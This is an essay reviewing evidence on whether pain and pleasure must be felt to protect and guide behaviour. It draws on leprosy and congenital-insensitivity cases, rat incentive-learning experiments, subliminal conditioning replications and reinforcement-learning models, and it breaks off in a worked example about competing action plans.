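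Charles, one of the most conscientious volunteers, was repairing a motorcycle engine when he came to a rusted bolt. He pushed hard on the wrench, got a shock and jerked back. He looked the job over, reached into his shirt and disconnected a wire. Then he forced the bolt loose and reconnected the wire. Brand, who was watching, says he knew then that the project had failed.

The project had taken five years and more than a million dollars. It ended partly because the equipment was expensive and unreliable, and could not interpret the many sensations that make up touch and pain. But Brand thought the worst problem was that the patient stayed in control and could always find a way around the system. He concluded that pain has to be unpleasant and has to persist whether or not the person wants it to.

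This story is better evidence that an alarm must be out of its owner's reach than that it must be felt, although writers often tell it to show that a warning has to hurt. The failure of the sounds and lights gives their view some support, but these warnings were also unreliable, and a sensible person pays less attention to an alarm that keeps going off for no reason. The electric shock was painful enough to make Charles jerk back, and he still overruled it because he could switch it off. The story is also a surgeon's recollection, written about twenty years later, with no count of how many patients ignored which signal or how many injuries they had.

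Messages read as part of a routine also work better than the glove would suggest. A physical therapist can find inflamed areas on a numb foot by measuring its temperature, and Bergtholdt reports that these checks worked as a "pain substitute" for monitoring the effects of shoes and walking. Brand describes a diabetes clinic that began asking patients to take off their shoes and socks so that staff could look for sores, and soon cut its amputation rate in half. In both cases, somebody reads the message at a time set aside for it, rather than in the middle of a job. More recently, Engineering News' *Smart glove helps leprosy patients* described a glove whose sensors map where pressure builds up on the hand during household tasks. This information could help a patient choose a safer way to do a task before starting it.

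A leprosy patient at Carville named Pedro had managed something similar without any equipment. He still had feeling in one nickel-sized spot on his left palm. He approached objects with the edge of his hand and picked up a cup of coffee only after testing its temperature with the spot, and he had kept the hand free of damage for fifteen years. The spot could presumably hurt as well as inform him, so his success does not show whether the pain or the information protected his hand.

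### People born without pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain lack even a faulty substitute for it. In Zhang and Haga's 2014 review of 91 patients, cited by James, 65 percent had broken bones, 30 percent had joints that dislocated repeatedly, and 24 percent had infections of the bones or joints. Another 29 percent had Charcot joints, which break down through repeated injuries that the person does not feel. Most of the fractures happened between the ages of one and seven, and the identified causes were usually minor, such as a short fall. These figures may be too high for milder cases, because people with the condition often come to a doctor's attention through an injury.

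Individual histories show how the damage accumulates. Yu, Tu and colleagues treated a boy who came to their clinic with five painless leg fractures, at six sites, in two years (*Conservative Treatment or Surgical Treatment*, 2020). *Mutant SCN9A Susceptible to Charcot Neuroarthropathy* describes a man of 42 who bit his fingers as a one-year-old and had repeated fractures and burns at ten. He often burned his fingers while smoking, and in his thirties his joints became swollen, unstable and deformed. He could tell hot from cold, but extreme heat did not hurt him.

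His older brother, who had similar symptoms, died in an accident. Nesse and Schulkin (2019), in *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders*, list early death among the results of being unable to feel pain, and a neurologist in Montreal told Brand that twenty was "a ripe old age" for someone with the condition. But some patients live much longer. Erdil, Bilsel and colleagues (2012), in *Total hip arthroplasty in a patient with congenital insensitivity to pain*, replaced the hip of a 37-year-old woman who had broken her legs several times. Case reports like these cannot provide a survival rate. According to *From the Destruction of Two Lumbar Segments to Thoracic‐Lumbar‐Pelvic Fusion*, doctors have reported only a few hundred cases worldwide of a form of the condition in which people also do not sweat. These patients can overheat, so the inability to feel pain may not be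 the cause of every early death among them.

The neurologist was talking about Jane, a student who was usually so careful that he called her a prize patient. One winter her car slid into a ditch. She tried to lift a wheel to get a mat under it, heard something crack and drove herself to the hospital, where an X-ray showed that her spine was broken. After a few weeks in a plaster cast she felt hot and tore it off with her bare hands. Her back healed badly, and one day when she bent over, the bones slid and cut through her spinal cord. She died at twenty of a urinary infection that had damaged her kidneys without any pain to warn her.

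Brand used her story to frighten his patients into being careful. He told them to think constantly about how they might be hurting themselves. Soon afterwards he found one patient, who had already lost both feet, leaning his stumps on a hot car engine while he pushed on a wrench. Brand writes that he never found a way to teach people who feel no pain what others learn from it.

Taught caution can fail for reasons other than people ignoring what they know. A toddler is too young to learn the rules. *Congenital insensitivity to pain and anhidrosis* reports that many patients' wounds are self-inflicted out of curiosity, and Brand mentions an eight-year-old girl who had pulled out all but nine of her teeth. Parents may not learn about an injury because the child doesn't cry. *From the Destruction of Two Lumbar Segments* describes a girl of about three who broke several bones. She could neither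 feel the breaks nor explain them, and she went without strict treatment long enough for them to heal badly. Even a careful adult who can't feel pain can miss appendicitis, because there is nothing to see.

Patients who feel no pain also damage their joints by staying in one position too long. Most people shift their weight every few minutes without thinking, which spares their cartilage. Dawkins notes that some patients set timers to remind themselves to change position. Nesse and Schulkin attribute the normal shifting to nociception, and they cite the view that pain occurs only after subtler cues have failed to protect the body. If they are right, some of the worst damage in these patients comes from the loss of signals that healthy people barely feel or don't feel at all, and it is evidence for the value of unfelt control signals as much as for the value of pain.

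In the remaining cases, people knew the danger and went ahead, as the man on the hot engine did. These cases fit Dawkins's argument well, but it is hard to tell how common they are, because the medical figures count fractures and ruined joints without separating people who ignored a risk from those who never noticed it.

Some people feel less pain than usual. Gwern discusses the Marsilis, an Italian family with a genetic mutation, who feel pain only briefly. They break bones and have many scars, but they avoid the most horrific injuries of people who feel no pain. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with different mutations, regularly burns and cuts herself doing housework. As a child she broke her arm roller-skating and did not get it treated until the bone had set at a strange angle. Brief or weak pain seems to protect people better than no pain but less well than normal pain, although these mutations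 may also have other effects. Cameron's may make her less anxious and more forgetful, for instance, and either could lead to accidents.

### How many false alarms are worth having

People sometimes feel pain when nothing is wrong. Nesse and Schulkin explain many of these pains by the *smoke-detector principle*, according to which false alarms are worth tolerating when they do little harm and a missed danger would do much more.

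Suppose an animal has a sore ankle. Resting it costs 10 units of fitness in lost feeding time, whether or not anything is wrong. If the ankle is damaged and the animal keeps walking on it, that costs 1,000. Let p be the probability that the ankle is damaged, and assume that rest prevents all the further harm. Walking on then costs 1,000p on average, and resting costs 10, so resting is better whenever

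1,000p > 10, or p > 0.01.

At a probability of exactly 1 percent, an animal that always rests loses 100 × 10 = 1,000 by resting over a hundred sore ankles. Ninety-nine of those rests are unnecessary, but the other one prevents a loss of 1,000, so the animal breaks even. At any higher probability, it gains. It can therefore have up to 99 false alarms for each real one without losing overall. If rest prevented only half of the harm, the threshold would rise to 2 percent and the limit would fall to 49 false alarms.

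Nesse and Schulkin point out that people can often take painkillers safely, as one would expect if many instances of pain are unnecessary. But people with osteoarthritis who take anti-inflammatory drugs tend to wear out their joints faster.

The principle concerns how readily an alarm should go off, and it applies equally to a kitchen smoke detector. But it also suggests why an animal should not judge the alarm by its own experience. If one alarm in a hundred signals a real injury, the chance that the first fifty are all false is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 percent. After fifty alarms, most animals would therefore have good grounds for thinking their alarm was broken. The leprosy patient with the screwdriver concluded this about his glove. Selection averages over many lives, so it can give the alarm more weight than one animal's record would justify, whether or not the alarm is felt.

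### When pain switches off

The same arithmetic gives the opposite result in an emergency, because responding does much more harm. If a lion is chasing the animal, the harm from stopping to rest the ankle might be 5,000, so the animal should keep running even if the ankle is certainly broken. Nesse and Schulkin say that endorphins, the body's own painkillers, reduce sensitivity to pain in severe danger, when an animal has to act despite its injuries.

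People's accounts of accidents fit this. LLRX's *Pain Science and the Administration of Justice* (2016) describes John Mitson, a farmer who caught his hand in a baler. He cut off the trapped hand, carried it to a neighbour and felt no pain.

The best-known observations come from the anaesthetist Henry Beecher, who studied 215 casualties from the beachhead at Anzio, Italy, in the Second World War. Brand reports that only one in four of the seriously wounded soldiers asked for morphine, although they could have had as much as they needed, and that many said they felt no pain at all. In Beecher's private practice, 80 percent of patients recovering from surgery had wanted morphine or a similar drug. He thought the difference arose because a soldier's wound meant he had got off the battlefield alive, while a civilian saw the operation as a disaster.

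Beecher's explanation differs somewhat from the evolutionary one. An animal needs its pain suppressed while it is still fleeing or fighting, but these soldiers had already escaped and could have felt pain without endangering themselves. Either their bodies were slow to restore the pain, or feeling relieved and safe also reduces it. The two groups of patients also differed in many ways besides the meaning of their wounds.

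Suppression fits fairly well with the claim that pain is hard to disregard, because it happens automatically and people cannot turn it on whenever pain is inconvenient. Mitson did not decide to stop feeling his hand. When a drug lets people suppress pain at will, they sometimes use it badly. Brand describes the basketball player Bob Gross, whose team doctor injected a strong painkiller into his foot in three places so that he could play on a badly injured ankle. During the game, a bone in the ankle snapped loudly enough for the crowd to hear. Gross felt nothing and ran up and down the court twice before he collapsed, and the damage ended his career.

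Suppression also suggests that the brain can take account of an injury before the person feels it, or even if they never do. To turn down pain only when the danger is worse than the injury, the body has to register both.

### An unfelt signal of equal force

All this evidence compares pain with a message or with no signal at all. Suppose the animal in Dawkins's honey example can have any of three alarm systems. The first gives it a neutral notice of tissue damage, which it largely ignores, so the notice never counts for more than −2. The second causes pain, which counts for −2 after a few stings and −12 after many. The third produces an unfelt control signal with the same strengths as the pain. The honey is worth 6 when the animal is moderately hungry and 15 when it is starving, and the animal eats if the sum of the two values is above zero.

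| Alarm system | Few stings, moderate hunger | Many stings, moderate hunger | Many stings, starving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral notice | 6 − 2 = 4, eats | 6 − 2 = 4, eats | 15 − 2 = 13, eats |
| Felt pain | 6 − 2 = 4, eats | 6 − 12 = −6, leaves | 15 − 12 = 3, eats |
| Unfelt control signal | 6 − 2 = 4, eats | 6 − 12 = −6, leaves | 15 − 12 = 3, eats |

The animal with the notice stays too long when there are many bees and it is only moderately hungry. Pain prevents that mistake and still lets a starving animal take the risk. The unfelt signal does the same, because the animal's choice depends on the size of the number and not on whether the number is felt. The example assumes that such a signal is possible, which a defender of felt pain may deny. But anyone who wants to show that feeling makes the difference has to compare pain with an unfelt signal of the same force.

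None of the cases does that. A dashboard light leaves everything to the driver's judgement. Brand's sounds and lights left everything to the patient's, and his electric shocks were felt. A fairer comparison would have been a glove that loosened the patient's grip whenever the pressure got too high, by an amount that depended on the danger, but none of the devices he describes acted on the hand itself. People with congenital insensitivity to pain lack both the feeling and whatever unfelt signals the same nerves normally trigger.

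James mentions experiments on mice in which researchers have disabled certain genes. These mice can still pull away from something harmful, but they no longer lick or guard a wound, or avoid the place where they got it. He takes this to show what animals lose when pain no longer feels bad. The mice have clearly lost some process that turns damage into long-lasting protective behaviour. But the experiments don't show that this process has to be felt, because nobody can remove the feeling from a mouse and leave the rest of the process in place.

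James accepts that an engineer might be able to build a robot that feels nothing but has damage signals that grow with the injury, compete with its other goals and persist until repair. He replies that such a system has apparently never evolved, despite the very long time available. He argues that every animal with good machinery for detecting damage also shows signs of felt pain. But those signs are behaviours such as guarding a wound, learning to avoid a place and giving up a reward to escape harm. An animal with an excellent unfelt alarm would do all these things, and James would conclude that it feels pain, so a survey of animals could never produce the counterexample he asks for.

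In the 2026 essay, Dawkins raises the possibility that competence can be conscious or unconscious, and that life on another planet might have evolved the unconscious kind. Why Evolution Is True objects that if both work equally well, genes for consciousness have no advantage. That is correct where the two compete. But if only felt alarms ever arose on Earth, they could have spread because they worked better than weaker alarms.

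The human body has some unfelt signals that nobody can overrule. Gwern observes that people can starve themselves to death but cannot kill themselves by refusing to breathe or to let their hearts beat. The signals that drive the heart are normally unfelt, and someone who faints from holding their breath starts breathing again while unconscious. These signals serve a simpler function than pain, though, since the heart never has to stop so that a person can get something else. A diver has to weigh the need for air against the reason for staying down, and while awake, the diver feels that need very unpleasantly. A defender of felt pain can point to this pattern, since feeling occurs where a need has to be balanced against other needs. The evidence would be stronger if someone could show that the balancing fails when only the feeling is missing.

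## How feelings may carry value into learning and planning

In *Hedonics*, the psychologists Dickinson and Balleine propose that an animal has one system that reacts to food, poison and injury and another that makes plans. On their *hedonic interface theory*, feelings carry information about the body's needs from the first system to the second. Without feelings, or something else that did the same job, an animal would still spit out poison but could not work out that a food was no longer worth looking for.

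### Watermelon and sugar water

The theory began with a holiday in Sicily. Dickinson ate his first watermelon at a fruit stall in Palermo, found it delicious, and was horribly sick that evening from drinking too much red wine. A couple of days later he was thirsty and walked back for more watermelon. The sight of the slices made him feel slightly sick for a moment, but he ignored this and took a bite. It was disgusting, and he has not knowingly eaten watermelon since.

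He later learned that a single bout of sickness can create a strong aversion to a new flavour, even if the sickness starts more than an hour after the meal. He was used to red wine, so he developed the aversion to the watermelon instead. This explained his disgust, but not why he still wanted watermelon and walked back to the stalls when his body was already prepared to reject it.

Dickinson and Balleine gave rats much the same experience. In a single session, thirsty rats learned to press a lever for sugar water, which was new to them. Straight afterwards, the experimenters injected them with a mild toxin that upset their stomachs. When the rats next had access to the lever, it delivered nothing, so they could only go by what they expected sugar water to be like. The illness made no difference to how much they pressed. Other rats had the same training and illness but drank some sugar water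 in a separate cage before the test, and they showed little interest in the lever.

According to Dickinson and Balleine, the reacting system responds directly to the state of the body. Rats normally reject a strong salt solution, but those short of salt swallow it readily the first time they taste it. The planning system stores beliefs, such as "the lever gives sugar water", and values, such as "sugar water is good". It has no direct access to what the reacting system has learned. When a rat tastes the sugar water again, the reacting system produces nausea. The rat feels this nausea during the taste, and the planning system then lowers the value of sugar water.

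Experiments on rats' brains support the division into two systems. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex learn to press a lever at a normal rate, but they do not press less when the reward loses its value. Healthy rats also keep pressing once extensive training has made it a habit. When experimenters temporarily switched off the infralimbic cortex in these trained rats, the rats started to take the reward's value into account again.

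### Learning what a drink is worth

An experiment that used thirst instead of poison gave a similar result. In *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992), 32 rats spent six days alternating between thirst (22.5 hours without water) and free access to water. Half drank a flavoured solution on the three thirsty days, and half on the other three. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for the solution. After the last training session, half of each group got as much water as they wanted. The next day, all the rats had half an hour with the lever, which no longer delivered anything.

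| First tasted the solution while | Tested while | Presses, as a percentage of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53 |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66 |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107 |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40 |

Rats that were not thirsty worked less for a drink only if they had already tried that drink when they were not thirsty, though one would expect them to work less either way. Each group had only eight rats, but the difference between the group that scored 40 percent and the other three was statistically significant.

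To check that these rats had not just become less active in general, Lopez and colleagues trained another 24 rats to press a lever for one solution and pull a chain for a different one. Each rat had tasted one of the solutions while thirsty and the other while not thirsty. When the rats were no longer thirsty, they did less of the action that had earned the solution they had tasted while not thirsty. They must have remembered which action produced which drink, and valued the two drinks differently.

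Psychologists call this *incentive learning*. It also happens with hunger, whether hunger rises or falls. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (2022) describes rats that learned to work for food when they were not hungry. When they later became hungry, they did not work harder until they had eaten the food while hungry. An older experiment by Hendersen and Graham, which Lopez and colleagues summarise, used an unpleasant stimulus. Rats that had learned to avoid a heat lamp in a hot room kept avoiding it in a cold room, where the warmth should have been welcome, unless they had already experienced the lamp in the cold.

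The psychologist Robert Rescorla found an exception, however: after one bout of illness, rats worked less for a food even though they hadn't tasted it again. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, suggest that whether rats need to taste the food again depends on how close an action is to the reward. They trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. Some of the rats became ill straight after drinking it. The next day, these rats did less of the action that came just before the sugar water, but just as much of the earlier one. In a second experiment, tasting the sugar water again reduced the earlier action but had no further effect on the later one.

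*Motivational control after extended instrumental training* reports that the effect of eating the food again also depends on how much the rats have practised with the lever. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, an essay on LessWrong, discusses rats that were short of salt for the first time in their lives. They acted as though they already knew salt water would be especially satisfying, although they had never tasted it while short of salt. So bodily needs can affect some behaviour even if the animal has never experienced the reward in that state. Hedonic interface theory is therefore best understood as a theory of planned actions some way removed from the reward.

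### Pleasure or an unfelt update

Dickinson and Balleine infer, mainly from experiments with drugs, that animals learn the value of a food through the pleasure or disgust they feel when they taste it. In one experiment, rats that had become ill after drinking sugar water tasted it again, some of them under ondansetron, a drug that reduces nausea. Those rats later pressed the lever more than rats that had tasted it again without the drug. The tranquilliser midazolam increases the mouth movements that rats make when they taste something they like. Rats that had eaten a food under midazolam later worked harder for it.

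Rats given ondansetron only during the lever test, after they had tasted the sugar water again, pressed the lever no more than usual. According to the neurologist Antonio Damasio's *somatic marker hypothesis*, an animal considering an action relives some of the feeling that the outcome caused before. If renewed nausea had been keeping the rats away from the lever, the drug should have made them press it more. Dickinson and Balleine conclude that an animal needs the feeling to set the value of a goal but can act on the stored value without feeling anything. Dickinson, for example, still avoids watermelon, though he does not know whether it would still disgust him.

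All these results also fit an account without feelings. Suppose the planning system stores a value V for sugar water, and each taste sends it a signal r that reflects how the body reacts. The system then moves its stored value some of the way towards the signal:

new V = V + a(r − V),

where a is a number between 0 and 1. Say that V is 10 after training, a is 0.8, and an upset stomach makes r equal to −10. A rat that does not taste the sugar water again gets no signal, so V stays at 10 and the rat presses the lever. After one taste, V falls to 10 + 0.8 × (−20) = −6 and the rat loses interest. If ondansetron weakens the reaction so that r is 0, V falls only to 2. Giving the drug during the test has no effect, because the rat tastes nothing and no signal arrives.

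The system can explain the experiments on thirst only if it stores separate values for when the rat is thirsty and when it is not. If the rat has never tasted the solution when it was not thirsty, the system has only the value for a thirsty rat, so it uses that value, which explains why these rats kept pressing. The signal r could be a feeling of nausea, but it could equally be an unfelt message from one group of neurons to another.

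Dickinson and Balleine accept that evolution might have used an unconscious device for this. They compare it to a sensor in an industrial plant that turns the pressure in a vessel into a number a computer can use. They claim that evolution in fact used conscious experience, through a neural process they call mysterious. Their evidence is largely that the rats behaved as Dickinson did, and that he felt disgusted. But even in his case, his bodily reaction could have caused both the feeling and the change in what he wanted.

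Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson were more careful in 1992. They knew of no direct evidence that thirst changes how pleasant a food is, and thought it unclear what happens during incentive learning, though they found it tempting to suppose that an animal's state changes a food's pleasantness, which then sets its value. Later evidence also suggests that pleasure does not fully explain a food's value. *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* (2022) reports that when animals discover how nourishing a new-tasting food is, the change in how pleasant it tastes is small compared with the change in how strongly they want it. Researchers had expected the change in pleasantness to account for the whole effect.

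Neuroscientists can study this change in a food's value without settling whether the animal feels it. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* (2018) links a similar change in mice to an area at the front of the brain. To show that the feeling matters, an experimenter would need to find that a subject still wanted a food after its taste set off the usual bodily reaction without any felt nausea. Rats can't say whether they feel sick, so this experiment would have to use people.

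### A stand-in for fitness

Moncoucy and colleagues start from the more general problem that no animal can observe its own fitness, because fitness depends on things it cannot measure, such as the future gene pool. A peacock's tail may signal his strength and fertility to a peahen, but not to the peacock himself. Hunger, thirst and pain, by contrast, are private signals that convey to an animal roughly how good or bad its situation is and push it to act.

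Such signals are useless unless something in the animal responds to them. Moncoucy and colleagues argue that valence therefore evolved together with "consumer systems", which use the signals to control behaviour. A simple consumer system helps an animal escape what is hurting it now. More advanced ones let it remember what hurt, anticipate it and weigh it against other things it wants. They hold that a signal is felt only when systems of this kind use it.

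They expect critics to reply that unconscious systems could also signal value, and they agree. So they also argue that experiences become goals in themselves. Someone who eats honey for pleasure wants the taste, and is not trying to get calories or stimulate opioid receptors. If so, we cannot fully explain their behavior without mentioning the experience.

A goal of this kind can stop matching the fitness it used to stand for. Suppose that eating s grams of sugar a day changes an animal's fitness by s − s²/100 units, which is highest at 50 grams. If the animal can never find more than 40 grams a day, more sugar is always better, and a taste for sweetness leads it to the best diet available. An upper limit on the taste would make no difference, so selection would not favour one. But if its descendants can easily get 150 grams a day and still want as much as possible, their fitness changes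 by 150 − 225 = −75 units.

Moncoucy and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the principle in economics that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. They also mention masturbation and BASE jumping, which people enjoy without any obvious benefit to their evolutionary fitness. They think consciousness began as an adaptation and then became a runaway process. They accept that some of these activities may turn out to have evolutionary benefits, such as showing off physical ability to a potential mate.

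The drift in the sugar example does not depend on feeling, though. An animal that maximised an unfelt score for sweetness would make the same mistake. The argument about experiences as goals applies better to people, who can say that they want to taste honey again. Saying this shows that they think of the experience as their goal. But someone who believes that experiences have no effects can reply that this thought is a brain process, and that the brain process causes the behaviour.

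### Which part of pain moves people

Brain damage and surgery can partly separate the sensory component of pain from the affective component. People with pain asymbolia or a cingulotomy, for example, can still say where a pain is but do not mind it. Moncoucy and colleagues add that people with asymbolia do not seem distressed and do not ask the examiner to stop a painful test, and conclude that pain is useful because it is unpleasant.

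The evidence comes from small numbers of very different patients. Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda (1988), in *Asymbolia for pain*, described six people, all with damage on one side of the brain that included the insula, a region folded deep inside the cortex. People who have had a cingulotomy have a surgical injury in a different part of the brain and usually a long history of severe pain. Opioids can make people mind their pain less without any brain injury. People in all three groups may say that they no longer mind their pain, but this does not show that they have all lost the same thing.

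The six patients also failed to react normally to threatening gestures, and most ignored spoken threats. A threat can frighten people before anything hurts, so the damage may have impaired a general tendency to protect the body. The loss of unpleasantness may be only one part or one result of that impairment.

*Pain affect without pain sensation in a patient with a postcentral lesion* (Ploner, Freund and Schnitzler, 1999) reports the opposite case, in a man whose stroke had damaged brain areas that process bodily sensation. When the researchers applied painful laser pulses to his left hand, he could not describe what he felt or locate it more precisely than somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder. He rejected words such as "hot" and "burning", but he said that the feeling was clearly unpleasant and that he wanted to avoid it.

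The cases suggest that the affective component of pain makes people want to do something about an injury, while the sensory component lets them know which part of the body to protect. The man with the stroke would not have known which finger to pull away. But his case is the only one of its kind here, and in these studies the unpleasant feeling and the urge to act never occurred separately.

Moncoucy and colleagues also cite asymbolia as support for their idea that signals are not felt until a consumer system uses them. But people with asymbolia still feel something, since they can say where they are in pain. At most, the condition shows that a sensation stops being unpleasant when certain systems no longer respond to it.

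### Learning from symbols that people cannot see

Another way to look for a function of consciousness is to ask what people can learn without it. Newen and Montemayor's claim that pain allows learning in new situations depends on what unconscious learning cannot do. Simple forms of unconscious learning seem possible. For example, people can learn to associate one stimulus with another without being aware of them. Researchers disagree more about *instrumental learning*, in which people or animals use rewards and punishments to learn which actions to take.

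Pessiglione and colleagues (2008), in *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, reported that people could learn the value of a symbol without consciously seeing it. They hid the symbols by *masking*, which means showing each one briefly between two other patterns. One symbol meant that taking a risk would win money, and another meant that it would lose money. People learned to take the risk more often after the winning symbol. In two later experiments, Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, also found learning from hidden symbols, but only when people paid attention to where the symbol appeared.

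A possible explanation is that people in these experiments sometimes glimpsed the symbols. In *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*, Skora, Yeomans and colleagues (2021) found no learning when they strictly controlled for awareness. In the later studies by Skora's group, people said after each trial whether the symbol was symmetrical and whether they had any confidence in their answer, even a hunch. The researchers discarded every trial on which someone answered correctly with any confidence.

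Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2022), in *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning*, looked for signs in people's heartbeats that they had learned from hidden symbols. The heart normally slows more after bad feedback than after good feedback if the feedback is useful for learning. Forty people took part, each completing 120 trials, and the main analysis included 27 of them after the researchers excluded, among others, those who saw the symbols too often. Their hearts slowed more after a loss than after a win when they had glimpsed the symbol, but not when they hadn't seen it. This suggests that people weren't learning from the hidden symbols without showing it in their choices.

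Skora's group also repeated the 2008 experiment in a registered replication, submitting their plan for review before collecting the data. The replication found positive evidence that people had not learned. FORRT's database of replications lists the outcome as "failed" in its entry *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*.

Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024), in *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*, then asked whether people could use a hidden symbol after learning about it consciously. They tested 38 people and analysed learning in 25 of them. Each person tried to learn about one pair of visible symbols and one pair of masked ones, with 70 trials for each. The researchers measured learning by

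d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is how often people approach the winning symbol, F is how often they approach the losing symbol, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A score of zero means that people cannot tell the symbols apart.

With visible symbols, the average d′ was 2.90, which is roughly what someone would score by approaching 93 percent of the winning symbols and 7 percent of the losing ones. With masked symbols, it was 0.03. The masked-symbol data were about 17 times as likely if people had learned nothing as if they had learned on the scale found in an earlier experiment with visible symbols. When the researchers masked symbols that people had just learned, people could no longer do the task, and their d′ was −0.26, which was not significantly different from zero.

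The newest of these experiments makes it harder to explain the results by a lack of feeling. Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025), in *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, tested whether hidden symbols could set off habits. They recruited 100 people and analysed the results of 75. Over 400 training trials, people learned which symbols to take and which to pass to collect one brand of ice cream and avoid another. The researchers then changed which ice cream was valuable, so people had to reverse their response to some of the symbols.

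When the symbols were visible, habits interfered with people's choices. People took 86 percent of the symbols that had always been valuable, but only 54 percent of those that had just become valuable. They passed 86 percent of the symbols that had never been valuable, but only 67 percent of those that had lost their value. When the symbols were masked, these differences disappeared. People took 46 percent of the symbols that were still valuable and 44 percent of the newly valuable ones, and they passed 56 percent of both kinds of worthless symbol. They probably passed slightly more often because they tended to do nothing when unsure.

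On the standard account, a habit links a stimulus directly to a response, regardless of what the outcome is currently worth. So if a masked symbol cannot trigger even a habit, masking must interfere with more than the feeling of value. Skora and colleagues suggest that masked symbols may not reach the brain areas that link an outcome to the choice that caused it. People might then fail to learn because too little information about the symbol reaches those areas, whether or not the brain needs feelings to learn.

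Moncoucy and colleagues cite the earlier studies by Skora's group as rather decisive evidence that instrumental learning requires awareness. They conjecture that this is because people have to feel a reward to make full use of it. But people in these experiments saw a gold token or a crossed-out one after each choice, and presumably felt pleased or disappointed. They were not aware of the symbol that came before the token. To test the conjecture, researchers would have to let people see the symbol but give them a reward they could not feel.

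*What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* (2022), a review of research on whether fish are sentient, describes an experiment in which former opioid addicts pressed a lever for doses of morphine so small that they said they could not feel them. If they were right about what they felt, an unfelt reward was enough to keep them working. But they might have missed a very faint feeling, and the experimenters had told them what to do, so they had not learned the task from the reward. The review notes that nobody knows whether people could learn such a task from scratch with rewards they do not notice.

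## Machines that learn from reward, and two replies

Engineers already build machines that learn to avoid harm, without trying to give them feelings. Suppose engineers train a self-driving car with a reward signal that penalises danger, and what the car learns directly controls its steering and brakes. It seems the car could do well without feeling anything. Kolodny and colleagues call it an "AI zombie", after the *philosophical zombie*, an imagined duplicate of a conscious being that feels nothing. They ask why we have feelings if it is possible to function well without them.

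### How a machine learns from reward

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries out actions and receives a number, the reward, after each one. Training changes the program so that it collects more reward over time. Many such programs store a value V(s) for each situation s, which is the total reward they can expect from that point on. After each step the program calculates a *prediction error*:

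δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Here r is the reward it has just received, V(s) is the value of the situation it was in, and V(s′) is the value of the situation it is in now. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the car is driving close to a row of parked cars, a situation with a value of 2. It scrapes a door, which gives it a reward of −5 and ends the drive, so the next value is 0. If the discount is 0.9, then

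δ = −5 + 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −7.

The result was 7 below the program's prediction. If the program corrects by half the error, its stored value for driving close to parked cars falls from 2 to −1.5. A rat's stored value for sugar water could change in much the same way after the rat tastes it and feels sick.

The term for the next situation lets the program trace a bad result back to an earlier action. Say the car reached the parked cars by turning into a narrow street, and the value of making that turn was 1.8. Before the accident, the turn produced no error, because 0.9 × 2 − 1.8 = 0. The next time the car turns into the street, the error is 0.9 × (−1.5) − 1.8 = −3.15, although nothing has gone wrong on this drive. After a few more drives, the car will take another route if it knows a better one. With subtraction and multiplication, the program has begun to solve the *credit assignment problem*,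 which is the problem of working out which earlier action led to a bad result.

Kolodny and colleagues conclude that information alone is enough for motivation, later aversion and the assignment of blame. They apply the same reasoning to regret. Other researchers have suggested that regret helps people follow their group's norms, but Kolodny and colleagues ask why it has to be painful when a person could just make a mental note not to repeat the action.

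The car depends on engineers to decide what counts as a reward. In *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI*, Edelman (2022) points out that a reward function that works everywhere is extremely difficult to write, which limits the use of reinforcement learning outside games and similar tasks. But natural selection supplies rewards for animals, and it can build in a dislike of damaged tissue just as an engineer can build in a penalty for scraped doors. So this difficulty does not show that feelings have a function.

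### Pain as the price of control

Kolodny and colleagues accept the challenge and look for a function of pain other than motivating or teaching an animal. They propose that pain is a cost imposed on plans of action that compete to control the body. A plan has to use up some of a limited resource to get control, so overconfident plans eventually run out of it.

The idea comes from the biology of *costly signalling*. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi suggested that a peacock's tail is a reliable sign of quality because it is a handicap that only a strong male can bear. Chicks begging for food are a similar case. Suppose that loud begging uses 3 units of energy, and that a morsel is worth 8 units to a hungry chick and 2 to a full one. Only the hungry chick gains by begging, so the parent can trust that a loud chick is hungry. Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues note in *Honest signalling made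 simple* that biologists often explain honest communication this way, but that the usual handicap models have recently drawn several criticisms.

Kolodny and colleagues give two reasons why signals between the parts of a single animal would need testing, even though the parts live or die together. They cite Zahavi's argument that signals need testing even between partners with the same interests, because messages can contain errors. They add that plans within one brain compete, because the body can carry out only one at a time.

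The theory uses an *actor-critic architecture*, a common design in reinforcement learning. An actor chooses what to do, and a critic estimates how well things are going and uses the prediction error to correct the actor. In this version there are many actors, each with its own plan and its own store of confidence, which is separate from the reward that drives ordinary learning. To take control, an actor must give up a fixed amount of its confidence, the same for every actor, and pain is this loss. Good results, which the animal feels as pleasure, restore the actor's confidence.

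Their example is someone reaching for blackberries deep in a bramble bush. The thorns hurt and the person is inclined to pull back, but something makes them push on. Afterwards, the person compares the berries with the scratches and with how confident they were, and becomes more or less willing to push through thorns next time.

The theory has no exact rules yet, so these numbers are only an illustration. Suppose three plans for getting the berries have balances of 10, 6 and 2, and taking control costs 5. The plan with the highest balance takes control if it can pay. Only that plan pays, and it earns 7 if it succeeds.

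| | Reach straight in | Hook the branch with a stick | Crawl underneath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance at the start | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Reaching in pays 5 and fails | 5 | 6 | 2 |
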